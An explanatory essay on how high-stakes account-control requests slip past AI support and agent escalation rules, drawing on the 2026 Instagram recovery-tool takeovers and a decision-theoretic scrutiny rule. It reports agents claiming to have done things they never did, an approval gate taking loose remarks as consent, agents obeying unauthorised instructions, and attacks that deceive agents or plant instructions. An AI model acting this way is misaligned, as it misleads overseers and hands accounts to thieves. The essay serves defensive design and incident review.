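# High-Stakes Requests Disguised as Routine: Defending AI Escalation Rules

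## What escalation rules do and how a disguised request gets past them

An escalation rule determines which requests an AI system may handle alone and which go to a stronger check or to a person. Companies use these rules in customer support, payments and AI agents, which are systems that take actions through software as well as answer in text. Most requests are classed as low-risk and follow the routine path, which has few or no checks. The rest wait for proof of identity or for a human or automated reviewer. The rule should sort requests by their stakes, meaning the harm that would follow if the system granted a request to the wrong person or for the wrong purpose.

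A disguised request is a high-stakes request whose sender presents it so that the rule treats it as low-stakes. On a support desk, the sender usually wants an account-control action, which is a change to the email address, password or second factor (such as a code sent by phone) that determines who controls an account. Customers request these changes every day, and nearly all of them are entitled to them. Changing an email address carries the same stakes whether the owner or a thief requests it, so the stakes don't indicate who is asking.

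### Why systems sort requests

A desk could do without an escalation rule by sending everything to its strongest check, but that would take more money and time. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions taken within OpenAI by Codex, the company's coding agent. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a closed-off area where the agent can do only limited damage. The other 720 reached outside it, and under manual approval each would have stopped the work until a person answered.

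A rule that escalates too much can also wear out users' patience and weaken the check on the few requests that needed it. Trębacz and colleagues describe users who respond to constant prompts by switching the restrictions off or writing very broad exceptions. They report that a sizable minority inside OpenAI let the agent run any command that starts with the word "python". Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts and start 25% of interactive sessions with the prompts bypassed, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Amazon's cloud division, AWS, warns in *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* that sending every action to a reviewer produces rubber-stamp approvals.

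*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assumes that people cannot approve every step in a long chain of actions, and ties oversight to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of each step. It also lets developers relax approval once an agent has proved reliable. But that record is weak evidence of how the agent will handle disguised requests, because an operator can learn little from months of correct work for ordinary customers about how the agent treats someone who is trying to fool it.

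### One request in four stages

Suppose the example desk, a support desk invented here to compare defences, receives a request for help. Granting it would put a new email address on somebody's account. The system reads the request, classifies it, chooses how to handle it and acts.

When the desk reads a request, the sender controls almost everything about it, including the wording, the stated reason, the claimed identity and any attached document. The desk can add only information it already has, such as the account's history. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an AI agent to a customer-service worker whom outsiders constantly try to mislead. Detecting a malicious message is then as hard as detecting a lie, often without the context that would expose it, and filters placed in front of the agent usually miss well-developed attacks.

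*SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) used simulated attackers to measure how far an attacker can get with messages alone. The attackers could send messages to an AI agent from outside the user's device but could not alter the agent's instructions or the output of its tools. An attack counted as successful if the agent moved money without authorisation or gave away sensitive information. On the Chinese-language tasks, success rates across the eleven models ranged from 16.9% to 84.3%. Every model verified fewer than 32% of the claims that needed verification, even though it had tools for doing so.

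Designs differ most in how they classify requests, because the attacker's influence depends on what the rule takes as input. If the rule relies on a request's wording, the sender controls the evidence. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* recommends rating each tool as low, medium or high risk, based on whether it can change anything, whether the change is reversible, what account permissions it needs and how much money is involved. A sender cannot alter these properties by rephrasing the request. High-risk actions, such as large refunds and payments, go to a person. CMSWire's *When AI Agents Can Act, Permission Rules Are the New Guardrails* lists refunds, address changes and changes to account entitlements among the support actions that often need stricter approval.

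AWS would add signals about the particular request, such as its frequency, time of day and source location, some of which an attacker can influence. It also insists that fixed logic make the final classification. A language model exposed to the same untrusted content as the request could be misled into rating the request low-risk, so its rating may serve only as an input that the fixed logic checks again. In their review of the field, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that a risk score may determine whether a permitted action needs an extra step but must not replace a flat prohibition.

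The stakes of a request become fully visible only at the tool call, the action that an agent takes through software, such as sending a payment. A rule that runs on the opening message relies on a prediction of which tool call will follow. In the support example in OpenAI's guide, a triage agent passes a question about a recent purchase to an order agent, which has one tool for tracking orders and another for starting refunds. If requests are classified by topic when they arrive, looking up an order and starting a refund fall into the same class, even though only the refund can pay out money.

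The system usually chooses a request's path by looking up its class in a table that the attacker cannot edit, but the attacker can still influence the choice indirectly. Where chat, phone and app apply different rules, the attacker can pick the most lenient channel, so the desk is about as strict as that channel. The attacker also benefits from every exception the operator has already made. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the automated reviewer in Codex checks only requests to cross the sandbox boundary, not actions the sandbox already permits. The boundary is in effect the escalation rule, and a harmful action inside it gets no review. For the same reason, AWS advises against blanket grants that approve all future operations of one type.

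The system then acts with its own authority. The attacker supplies a parameter, in this case the new email address, and needs no credential because the desk has one. Surapani and colleagues treat this as a case of the confused deputy, an old problem in computer security in which a program with legitimate powers uses them on behalf of someone who lacks them. Their remedy begins by separating authentication, which establishes who is asking, from authorization, which decides whether that party may have this particular thing done. A model's decision to call a tool does neither, so the surrounding system has to do both before anything happens. A desk that skips these checks relies entirely on the class it assigned earlier, which may be based on the sender's own words.

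### Three failures with the same result

After a takeover, the owner is locked out, and the desk's records may show only a completed request. At least three different faults can lead to a takeover.

One is misclassification. The rule treated the request as harmless and sent it down the routine path, where no check could stop it, so better checks elsewhere would have made no difference.

A disguised request can also get through because a check is missing. The system treats the request as sensitive, but the verification that should follow does not take place. In the Instagram takeovers of 2026, according to Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), the support tool worked as intended, but a separate code path did not check whether the requester's email address matched the account's. A missing check can even look like a completed one. He et al. counted how often an agent claimed to have done something,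 such as calling the police, without using the tool that would have done it. They found 54 such claims for OpenAI's GPT-6 on the Chinese tasks and 195 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6. An agent may therefore report a check that never ran, so the tool's log gives operators better evidence than the agent's own account.

The remaining fault is a wrong approval, in which the check runs but the person or model reviewing the request approves it when they shouldn't. This can happen even when the reviewer sees the danger. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated gate that allows or blocks proposed tool calls. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the gate identified the action as dangerous but then treated a loosely related remark by the user as consent.

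Each fault needs a different repair. Retraining the classifier does not restore a missing check, and hiring more reviewers does not help with requests that never reach them. To tell the faults apart, an investigator needs the class that the rule assigned, proof that the check ran, and the reviewer's verdict along with the information the reviewer had. AWS recommends logging the reviewer's identity, the operation, the decision, and the times of notification and response, but those logs begin at escalation. Unless the desk also records the class of requests it did not escalate, a misclassified request and one whose check silently failed may leave the same trace.

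### Honest mistakes, forbidden text and planted instructions

Many harmful actions involve no deception. A customer may name the wrong account. An agent may believe that a resource exists only for testing when other people depend on it, which Anthropic lists as an honest mistake. Anthropic distinguishes such mistakes from overeager behaviour, in which the agent understands the goal but goes beyond what the user authorised. A good check on the action itself would stop both mistakes and attacks, but the difference between them matters when measuring how well the check works. Mistakes do not adapt to the rule, whereas an attacker who is refused can try a different approach, as the simulated attackers of He and colleagues did. The miss rate, the share of dangerous requests or actions that a check lets through, may therefore be low on a collection of accidents and much higher under attack.

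A disguised request also differs from a jailbreak, which is an attempt to make a model produce text that its developer has forbidden. A filter can at least look for forbidden text, but a disguised request may contain nothing objectionable. Changing the email address on an account is an ordinary service, but a model that does it for the wrong person can hand over the account, even if it refuses every forbidden topic.

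Prompt injection overlaps with both. It means planting instructions in content an AI reads in order to redirect what the AI does. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* stresses that these instructions come from a third party, neither the user nor the AI. Planted text can carry a disguised request into a system, but lying directly to a support desk is not prompt injection. A model that resists one kind of attack may not resist the other. When He and colleagues had their attackers add planted instructions to the deception, the success rate rose from 16.9% to 42.5% against GPT-6 but fell from 35.0% to 15.6% against Opus 4.6.

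### The example desk and its baseline cost

The numbers for the example desk are invented, and they stay fixed so that defences can be compared on the same traffic. The desk receives 100,000 requests a month. Of these, 2,000 end in an account-control action, and 100 of the 2,000 are takeover attempts. A successful takeover costs $5,000. A strong check costs $4 and stops 98% of the attempts that reach it.

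The desk's first rule flags requests by their wording alone. Each month it sends 500 requests to the strong check, including 10 of the 100 takeover attempts. The checks cost 500 × $4 = $2,000. The 90 unflagged attempts all succeed, costing 90 × $5,000 = $450,000. Of the 10 flagged attempts, 2% get through, an average of 0.2 takeovers a month, which adds $1,000. The monthly total is $453,000.

Some of the rule's statistics look respectable. One flagged request in 50 is a takeover attempt, against one in 1,000 across all traffic, so a flag makes an attempt 20 times as likely. The false alarm rate, the share of harmless requests that the rule stops, is 490 out of 99,900, or about 0.5%. But the miss rate is 90%, and practically the whole cost comes from there. Two crude alternatives give a sense of scale:

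| Policy | Strong checks | Takeovers without a check | Takeovers despite a check | Monthly total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | $0 | $500,000 | $0 | $500,000 |
| Rule based on wording | $2,000 | $450,000 | $1,000 | $453,000 |
| Strong check on every request | $400,000 | $0 | $10,000 | $410,000 |

Checking every request costs less than using the rule, even though 99,900 of the 100,000 checks fall on harmless requests. The table leaves out the inconvenience to the customers who made them, and it assumes that the strong check always runs. If a fault silently disabled the check, all 10 flagged attempts would also succeed and takeovers would again cost the full $500,000, but the rule's miss rate would still be 90%.

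Real prices vary widely. Gartner (2026), a consultancy, forecasts that by 2030 a support case resolved by generative AI will cost more than $3, so the desk's $4 check is plausible, although resolving a case and verifying a customer are different jobs. The FBI's *Account Takeover Fraud via Impersonation of Financial Institution Support* (2025) reports more than 5,100 complaints since January 2025 and over $262 million in losses, roughly $51,000 per complaint. Those cases concern bank, payroll and health savings accounts, and a social media or shopping account may be worth far less to a thief. If the loss per takeover is below about $4,500, the rule based on wording costs less than universal checking, even though it still misses 90 of every 100 attempts.

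## Tracing how account takeovers passed as routine support requests

A reviewer traces a takeover backwards from the action that gave the thief control. The reviewer establishes what the thief asked for, how the escalation rule classed the request, which check should have run and why it didn't stop the action. The Instagram takeovers of spring 2026 suit this kind of review because Meta, Instagram's owner, described the fault to state authorities and some of the attackers published a video, so the two versions can be compared.

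### What the attackers asked the recovery tool to do

According to Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025), the company had begun offering its AI support assistant to people who could not log in, starting with selected cases in the United States and Canada. At the wider launch in March, Meta (2026) said the assistant was designed to help resolve account problems "from start to finish".

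In its letter of 5 June 2026 to Nebraska's attorney general, Meta calls the exploited system High Touch Support, an AI-assisted tool for users locked out of Instagram. A user could ask the tool to email a password reset link. The system should have refused if the address the user gave differed from the one on the account, but because of a bug in a separate code path, it sent the link to the address the user gave anyway.

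That comparison makes an emailed link a test of identity. If the link can go only to the address on file, a stranger who requests it can't use it without access to the owner's mailbox. Without the comparison, the link goes to whoever requested it, and that person can set a new password.

The attackers' video, as Krebs on Security (2026) describes it, shows a slightly different sequence, in which the chatbot linked a new email address to the account and then sent that address a one-time password reset code. SecurityWeek also reports that the attackers had their own address linked to the target account. Both versions end in an account-control action, so both called for proof of ownership. But they may need different fixes, because a check on changes to the registered address would not stop a reset link from going to an address that is never added to the account.

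Neither Meta's letter nor the press coverage gives the system's classification of these requests. The tool could evidently complete a password reset without human involvement, so at least some resets followed the routine path, with the address comparison as the main barrier. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, thinks the attack hardly qualifies as prompt injection. He criticizes Meta for connecting a support bot to a process in which a single request could take over an account.

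### Six weeks and up to 20,225 accounts

The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* lists 20,225 people affected, including 30 Maine residents. The filing gives 17 April as the date the breach began and 31 May as the date it was discovered, according to Gizmodo's *Meta Says Thousands of Instagram Accounts Were Breached*. That averages about 450 accounts a day over the 45 days.

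this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* reports the figure as "at least 20,225", but Meta presents its count as a maximum. The company counted users whose password had been reset through the tool, who had no two-factor authentication and whose accounts an unauthorised person had probably entered. Some of those people, Meta notes, may have been owners recovering their own accounts. The count is an upper bound only under that definition, however. If attackers took any account that did have two-factor authentication, it is not in the total.

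The start date is also uncertain. MacRumors' *Meta AI Support Bot Helped Hackers Hijack Instagram Accounts* (2026) cites a report that hackers had known of the flaw since March, so 17 April may be only the earliest misuse Meta could trace. Meta discovered the problem on the same day that, according to Krebs on Security, word of it began to spread on Telegram. Meta did not explain in its letter how it found out, but the timing suggests that publicity may have alerted it before its own monitoring did.

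Meta could have detected the fault much sooner by counting reset links sent to addresses not on the account. That count is zero when the comparison works, so even one such link is evidence of a fault. Meta would have needed to record the address on the account and the address receiving the link each time it sent one, outside the code that contained the bug. A random audit of completed resets could also have exposed the leak, though how soon would have depended on how many resets it sampled.

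On the day of discovery, Meta disabled the tool, removed the faulty code path and cancelled every outstanding reset link issued through it. It then put all potentially affected accounts behind a mandatory security checkpoint and told users to reset their passwords. It promised to repair the address check before relaunching the tool and said it was reviewing similar recovery processes on its other platforms.

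Meta's spokesman Andy Stone said on Monday, 1 June that the company had fixed the issue, but more users reported losing their accounts on Tuesday, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*. Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked* reports an unconfirmed claim that Meta had only removed a button and left the system behind it reachable. Some of the later alarm may have come from the clean-up, since Stone had warned that people might receive password reset notices. Meta's logs could settle whether the fix worked, because they should show if any link went to an unregistered address after 31 May.

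404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* reports that owners who lost their accounts found no way to escalate to a human. They had nobody to show proof of ownership to, even though the same tool had let a stranger in with very little proof.

### Tricked chatbot or missing check

Meta's explanation points to a missing check, but much of the coverage says hackers "tricked" the chatbot, which suggests they talked a model into a bad decision. Of the three faults, that would be a misclassification or a wrong approval. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, leans towards this second reading. He told Krebs on Security that chatbots are as open to persuasion as human support staff.

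Meta's claim that the fault was a bug in separate code, not its AI product, is self-interested but fits the other evidence better than the theory that attackers persuaded the model. The published demonstration involved a plain request with no elaborate story, and there is little sign that anyone had to argue with the model. Persuasion also tends to work unevenly, as it did in the simulated attacks by He and colleagues, whereas code that never compares the supplied address with the registered one fails in the same way for every unregistered address. A reviewer with access to a copy of the system could test this by sending an ordinary request with the wrong address for a test account. If the link arrives, the attack doesn't depend on tricking the model.

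A missing check is therefore the best-supported answer, though it may not be the only fault. MacRumors reports that the system asked some users for a selfie and that attackers used AI to get past this step. If so, a check ran in those cases but wrongly approved the attackers. Meta's statement that the tool "functioned as intended" also implies that the company deliberately let a conversational tool accept an address from a stranger and relied on code elsewhere to reject it. Because only one comparison separated a routine request from a takeover, a single bug was enough to let attackers through. A second check, run just before the link was sent, would have blocked the request regardless of the model's output.

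The repair creates a problem that Meta's letter does not discuss. Some people need account recovery because they have lost access to the mailbox they registered with, and a strict address match will refuse them along with the thieves. They need a different and stronger form of proof. If Meta does not provide one, complaints from honest users will push it to loosen the match again. A security blog quoted by Krebs on Security says that recovering a valuable Instagram account could already take weeks, and presumes that Meta built the assistant to make recovery easier.

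### Conflicting reports on two-factor authentication

Meta states in its letter that an attacker who reset a password could log in only if the owner had not enabled two-factor authentication. Krebs on Security reports that the hackers behind the video also told their followers the method failed on every account with two-factor authentication. Their statement gives Meta's claim some support, since attackers advertising a technique have little reason to understate what it can do.

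Jane Manchun Wong, a researcher known for finding unreleased features in apps, said attackers had taken over a secondary account of hers that had two-factor authentication enabled, according to Android Authority. MacRumors also writes that the tool appears to have bypassed two-factor authentication in some cases.

The confusion may come from the one-time code. Tangermann (2026), in *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access*, writes that changing the email address allowed hackers to complete two-factor authentication. But a code sent to an address the attacker has just supplied proves only that the attacker can read that mailbox, not that they own the account. Because the code looks like a second factor on the screen, someone watching a video of the process could easily mistake it for one.

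Some accounts may have been taken over by a different method during the same days. According to The Next Web, Meta confirmed that the Obama White House account was hacked but disputes that the attacker used this method. Neither explanation rules out that attackers bypassed the second factor in a few cases. For any disputed account, the login record would show whether the system demanded a second factor and what it accepted. The evidence so far suggests that the second factor stopped attackers in most cases because it ran at login, outside the recovery tool.

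### When a familiar location reassures the system

The attackers also appeared to be connecting from the owner's region, which many risk systems treat as a sign that a request is legitimate. Meta's *Account recovery & support* says that its systems recognise users' usual device and familiar locations, "making it easier to confirm your identity". MacRumors infers that Meta was verifying ownership by location. Meta's letter does not mention location, so location's role in the takeovers remains unconfirmed.

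The example desk shows how such a signal can become unreliable. Of its 2,000 account-control requests a month, 1,900 come from owners and 100 from thieves. Suppose 90% of the owners but only 10% of the thieves appear in a familiar region. The desk then gets 1,710 requests from owners and 10 from thieves in familiar regions, so about one in 172 of these requests is a takeover attempt. The desk might be tempted to check them less strictly.

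Suppose the thieves learn about the signal and all of them appear in the right region. The requests from that region now come from 1,710 owners and 100 thieves, so about one in 18 is from a thief. That is slightly worse than the one in 20 among all account-control requests, because a few honest owners are travelling and no longer counted. A desk that tuned its rule on the old figures would underestimate the risk almost tenfold, and no single request would reveal the change. Location may still help catch careless attackers, but a matching location shouldn't excuse anyone from proving ownership.

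### The same fault at a human help desk

A lawsuit by Clorox, the American cleaning products company, over an August 2023 cyberattack gives some reason to doubt The Next Web's argument that a human support agent would have verified the requester's identity before making the change. Clorox had outsourced its service desk to the IT company Cognizant, and it alleges that a hacker obtained employees' passwords by calling the desk and asking for them.

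The complaint includes three partial transcripts in which, according to Clorox, Cognizant's staff reset passwords without verifying the caller. Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* notes that they could have asked for an employee number or a manager's name. Clorox also says it had given Cognizant "straight-forward procedures" for authenticating callers, according to CRN's *Clorox Sues Cognizant For Allegedly Providing Network Credentials Without Authentication*. If that is right, the staff did not follow the procedures they had.

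Clorox puts its losses at $380 million, about $50 million for remedial work and the rest from being unable to ship products to retailers. The claim covers more than the harm from the password resets, because Clorox also says Cognizant hampered the clean-up, for instance by failing to deactivate certain accounts. At the example desk's average loss of $5,000 per takeover, $380 million equals the loss from 76,000 takeovers. That average hides large differences between accounts, and a rule based only on the label "password reset" cannot distinguish a dormant shopping account from one that gives access to a corporate network.

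Cognizant rejects the blame. It says that Clorox hired it for a narrow set of help-desk services, which it reasonably performed, and that it did not manage Clorox's cybersecurity. Its communications chief told CRN that Clorox's internal security system was "inept". Maxie Reynolds, a social engineering expert not involved in the case, told Reuters that a fair evaluation would need the full transcripts. She added that if the caller only had to ask, it was negligence rather than social engineering, Insurance Journal reports.

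In the latest ruling, in March 2026, a California state judge dismissed the claim of intentional misrepresentation but let most of the suit go ahead, Atkins (2026) reported on 25 March in *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing*. Clorox still has to prove its allegations.

If it does, the fault will be the one Meta described, a missing check. Human and automated support desks fail for different reasons, so they need different repairs. An employee can skip a step on one call and follow it on the next, so a company can improve matters with training, supervision and software that withholds the password until the employee records the answers. A bug in an automated path recurs for every caller until somebody changes the code. The automated desk is easier to fix completely, but it can fail thousands of times before then.

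### Support chatbots that act for whoever asks

Instagram's tool was not an isolated case in 2026. Inti De Ceukelaire, of the security company Intigriti, spent a few weekends testing AI customer-service chatbots and earned more than $50,000 in bug bounties, which are rewards companies pay for reports of flaws. He presented the findings at DEF CON 34, a security conference. *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?* (Heaton, 2026) summarises them for businesses.

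The clearest example is a feature that emails a customer a copy of the chat. Some chatbots did not properly check who was asking, so De Ceukelaire could make them send a deceptive message from the company's real support address to anyone he chose. Most operators would class emailing a transcript as harmless because it changes no password and moves no money, but it can do harm because the recipient trusts the sender. The company had underrated the action's risk and had also accepted an email's "from" address, which anyone can forge, as proof of identity.

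Heaton, who distinguishes this weakness from prompt injection, advises businesses to list every action their chatbot can take and ask the vendor how the sender is verified before each one. The bounties show that real companies had such flaws and thought them worth paying for, but not how common the flaws are, because bug hunters don't pick targets at random.

Workplace assistants can have the same problem. *Confused Deputies in Slack*, another presentation at DEF CON 34, by Beede, reports a month-long test of two AI agents that a company's staff used through Slack. One agent handled IT and security requests, and the other helped developers. Both used service accounts with excessive permissions and acted under those permissions instead of the requester's, which is known as the confused deputy problem. In such a case, the employee's identity may be genuine, but there is no check on what that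 employee is allowed to do.

### Questions for an incident review

The questions below are ordered from the action back to the rule, and then to similar requests. A reviewer should answer them from system logs wherever possible, not from the chat transcript or the agent's own report.

- **Which action gave the attacker control, and with what details?** For a password reset, the log should include the destination address as well as the account name. Without it, nobody can tell a reset for the owner from a reset for a thief.
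- **What class did the rule assign, and when?** The reviewer should list the inputs behind that class and mark each one that the sender could choose or imitate.
- **Which check should have run before the action?** Someone should be able to point to the place in the code or the written procedure that requires it. If there is no such place, the fault lies in the design.
- **Is there proof that the check ran?** An entry showing the two values compared and the result is good evidence. The absence of an error message is not.
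- **If the check ran, what persuaded it or the reviewer to approve?** A stranger may be able to supply the same evidence, as with a familiar location or a forged sender address.
- **Does a plain request, with no deception, still succeed?** A test account gives the answer. If the plain request goes through, work on making the model harder to persuade will not close the gap.
- **Does the repair hold in every channel?** Closing the visible entrance may leave the same action available through another app, the phone line or a direct connection to the software.
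- **How many other requests took the same path, and since when?** The count needs a stated definition, along with a list of the cases that the definition leaves out.
- **Who noticed first, and what could have revealed the fault earlier?** If the answer is a journalist or a Telegram channel, the operator should look for a number that ought always to be zero and start counting it.
- **Who was responsible for the check?** Where a contractor runs the desk, the contract should name the party that designs the check, the party that performs it and the party that tests whether it happens.
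- **What could the owner do?** The reviewer should find out whether the system warned the owner through the old contact details, how long the owner had to object, and whether a person was available to hear the objection.

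## Setting scrutiny by the worst class a request could plausibly belong to

Most password reset requests come from the account's owner, so a rule that goes by the most likely explanation will let nearly all of them through, including a thief's. Worst-plausible-class scrutiny checks a request as strictly as the most harmful class it could plausibly belong to requires, even if a harmless class is far more likely. The name isn't an established term, but the idea draws on decision theory and two decades of research into classifiers that face an opponent.

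An operator applies it in five steps:

1. List every action the system can take, including actions it can trigger through other software.
2. Rate each action by the harm it would do if the system took it for the wrong person, and by how easily someone could reverse it.
3. For each request, list the classes of action it could lead to.
4. Drop a class only if the evidence rules it out. A class that is merely unlikely stays on the list.
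5. Apply the scrutiny due to the worst class that remains.

Most of the difficulty lies in deciding what evidence may rule a class out.

### When a check is worth its cost

The ordinary way to ration checks is to compare their cost with the loss they prevent. A check is worthwhile when

probability of an attack × preventable loss > cost of the check.

At the example desk, the $4 check prevents 98% of a $5,000 loss, or $4,900. The threshold is therefore 4 / 4,900, or about 0.08%, so the desk should check any request with more than about a 1 in 1,225 chance of being a takeover attempt.

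This threshold explains why checking everything cost less than the rule based on wording. Attempts make up 0.1% of all traffic, which is above the threshold. The rate was still 0.09% (90 attempts) among the 99,500 requests that the wording rule did not flag, so a $4 check on each of those requests was worthwhile on average.

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, give a general version of the rule. It compares the odds that an item is malicious with a ratio of the losses from the possible errors, and with the example desk's numbers it gives the same 0.08%. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, study a system that can also reject an item outright. A cheap check scores each answer from a language model between 0 and 1. The system accepts answers with high scores, rejects those with low scores and runs a strong check on those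 in between. They prove that this kind of policy is optimal if the scores are calibrated, meaning that 90% of the answers scored 0.9 are correct, and likewise for every other score.

### Why the calculation fails when the attacker writes the evidence

A desk has to estimate the probability of an attack from similar earlier requests. Suppose that 50,000 requests a month read like delivery questions and that, until now, only five of them were takeover attempts. The estimated probability is 0.01% and the expected preventable loss is 49 cents, so the desk reasonably skips a check that costs $4. If the other 95 attackers then adopt the same wording, the true probability rises to 0.2% and the expected preventable loss to almost $10. Because its estimate comes from earlier requests, the desk still skips the check, and all 100 attempts succeed.

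Updating the estimate helps only for a while. Once the desk starts spending about $200,000 a month to check delivery questions, the attackers can word their requests as something else. Dalvi and colleagues point out that methods for tracking gradual changes in data do not solve this problem, because here the data change in response to the classifier.

They treat the problem as a game. Each change to a feature of a message has a cost to the attacker, who looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that will get the message classed as innocent. The attacker makes those changes only if they cost less than it gains by getting through. In experiments on spam, a classifier that anticipated these changes did far better than one trained in the standard way. However, they assume that each side knows the other's costs, which they concede is unlikely in practice.

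*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) extends the analysis to people who are not necessarily criminals. One player, the Jury, publishes a classifier, and the other, the Contestant, can change its features before the Jury classifies it. Rejection is worth −1 to the Contestant and acceptance +1, so a Contestant who would otherwise be rejected changes its features only if doing so lowers its payoff by less than 2. The paper gives the example of a school that selects pupils by the number of books in their parents' home. This number predicts success at school until parents learn that it matters and buy books just to raise it, without reading them.

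Hardt and colleagues argue that keeping the rule secret gives only weak protection, because details leak and outsiders can learn a lot from the decisions. They found efficient methods for designing a near-optimal classifier when the costs of changing features have a fairly simple structure, but in general even approximating the best classifier is computationally intractable. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) notes the same difficulty in finding a global optimum.

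Model routers, which send easy queries to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model, have a similar weakness if they route each query based on its text.

Few support desks have the data to estimate attackers' costs and compute the best response. Worst-plausible-class pricing requires a rougher judgement about which facts would cost an attacker more to fake than the account is worth. Hardt and colleagues observe that a spammer whose message contains a link to malware can't easily remove the link, because the message would lose its purpose. Similarly, a thief contacting a support desk can change the story, the tone and the stated reason, but eventually has to ask for the action that transfers the account.

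### Listing and rating the actions

If an action is missing from the inventory, it will be missing from every list of plausible classes. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard record of the classes of action an AI agent at a financial firm may and may not perform. The record describes a deployed system, including its tools and credentials, because the same product is far more dangerous with access to live systems than with read-only access to a test environment. It also covers what other agents may do on the agent's behalf. By that standard, if a support chatbot can hand a customer to a recovery tool, password resets belong in the chatbot's inventory.

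Tool descriptions are poor evidence for an inventory because, as Surapani and colleagues explain, they may be incomplete, out of date or written to mislead. The operator should therefore verify what each tool can do, and check again whenever the tool changes. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes software for running agents that sets each tool's level of review by what the tool can affect. The agent may act without asking if the software can undo the action or has limited in advance what the action can affect. Everything else goes to review by default.

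The rating should apply to an action together with its details, because one tool can do both harmless and harmful things. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) rates adding a private calendar event as a reversible, low-impact change, but puts rescheduling a meeting and notifying the attendees a tier higher. A password reset likewise needs a higher rating when the link goes to a new address instead of the one on file.

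*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) uses a three-tier scale simple enough for many support desks. The top tier covers actions that move money or send out a credential, the middle tier covers actions that send something away from the user or delete it, and the bottom tier covers reversible changes that stay with the user. The results also suggest that operators should not rely on agents to be more careful when more is at stake. Averaged over 16 models, agents followed instructions from someone without the authority to give them in 46% of runs when the action was reversible and in 45% when it involved money or credentials.

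Adding or averaging the ratings can hide the action that matters, and taking the highest rating avoids this. *Recursive Governance* (2026) gives a read-only internal tool a weight of 0.5 and an irreversible one, such as a wire transfer, a weight of 5. If the operator adds the weights, eleven harmless tools outrank one that can send money, so the paper replaces the sum with a bounded formula. An average can instead understate a single serious risk. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores agents from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including reversibility and the scale of potential harm. An agent with eleven scores of 1 and a single 3 has a low average of 1.17, but ARC rates it high-risk because any 3 is enough.

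Operators may also underrate the risk of actions that seem to stay inside the system. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes an agent that needs consent for each use of an external tool but can freely retrieve memories and dispatch work to other agents, on the grounds that these operations can't affect outside systems. But Surapani and colleagues cite research in which agents were more vulnerable to instructions planted in their memory than to direct ones. An agent that receives dispatched work may also have its own external tools. A cautious operator would rate each internal action by the worst outcome it could lead to.

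### The rule and its theory

Let C(r) be the set of classes that the evidence has not ruled out for request r, and let s(c) be the level of scrutiny due to class c. The scrutiny for the request is then

S(r) = max { s(c) : c in C(r) }.

Once a class is in the set, the probability that the request belongs to it no longer matters. Probability still helps set s(c), the scrutiny due to each class. On the example desk, 5% of account-control requests are takeover attempts, so a $4 check on one of them prevents an average loss of 0.05 × $4,900 = $245. Attackers can't lower that 5% by rewording their requests. The check pays for itself unless fewer than two of the 2,000 monthly requests are takeover attempts. A stricter version of the rule, which assumed that every request came from a thief, would require the $4 check for any action whose misuse could cost more than about $4.

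The formula is a case of max-min choice, choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The table gives the average cost per request on the example desk, assuming a misused order lookup does no harm.

| Class of request | No check | Strong check |
|---|---|---|
| Order lookup | $0 | $4 |
| Account-control action | $250 | $9 |

If a request could belong to either class, the worst average cost is $250 without a check and $9 with one, so the desk should check. If the evidence rules out an account-control action, the average cost is $0 without a check and $4 with one, so the desk can let the request through.

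Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) give this kind of choice a formal basis in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*. A decision maker does not know the true label y of a case x but has a prediction set C(x), a list of labels that contains the true one with probability at least 1 − α. The decision maker picks the action a that maximises the minimum utility u(a, y) over all y in C(x). Kiyani and colleagues prove that if α is below one half and the decision maker knows nothing else about the label, no other rule offers a better guarantee against the worst data distribution for which C(x) contains the true label with at least that probability.

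Conformal prediction is a statistical method for building such sets. It uses cases with known labels to determine how unlikely a label must be to be excluded. The method works with any predictive model, so a support desk could use it to list the plausible classes for a request, but two of its properties make that risky.

The coverage guarantee requires the old and new cases to be exchangeable, which roughly means that their order carries no information. Attackers who adapt to the rule break that condition. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2025) restores the guarantee for inputs that an adversary has altered by no more than a fixed amount. This makes the prediction sets larger, and some earlier methods return every possible label when the permitted alteration is large. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction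 Under Adversarial Attacks* (Qian and Xing, 2025) instead sets the cutoff using attacked examples, and finds that coverage can hold over a range of attack strengths. Both approaches suit small changes to an image better than changes to a support request, which the attacker can rewrite entirely.

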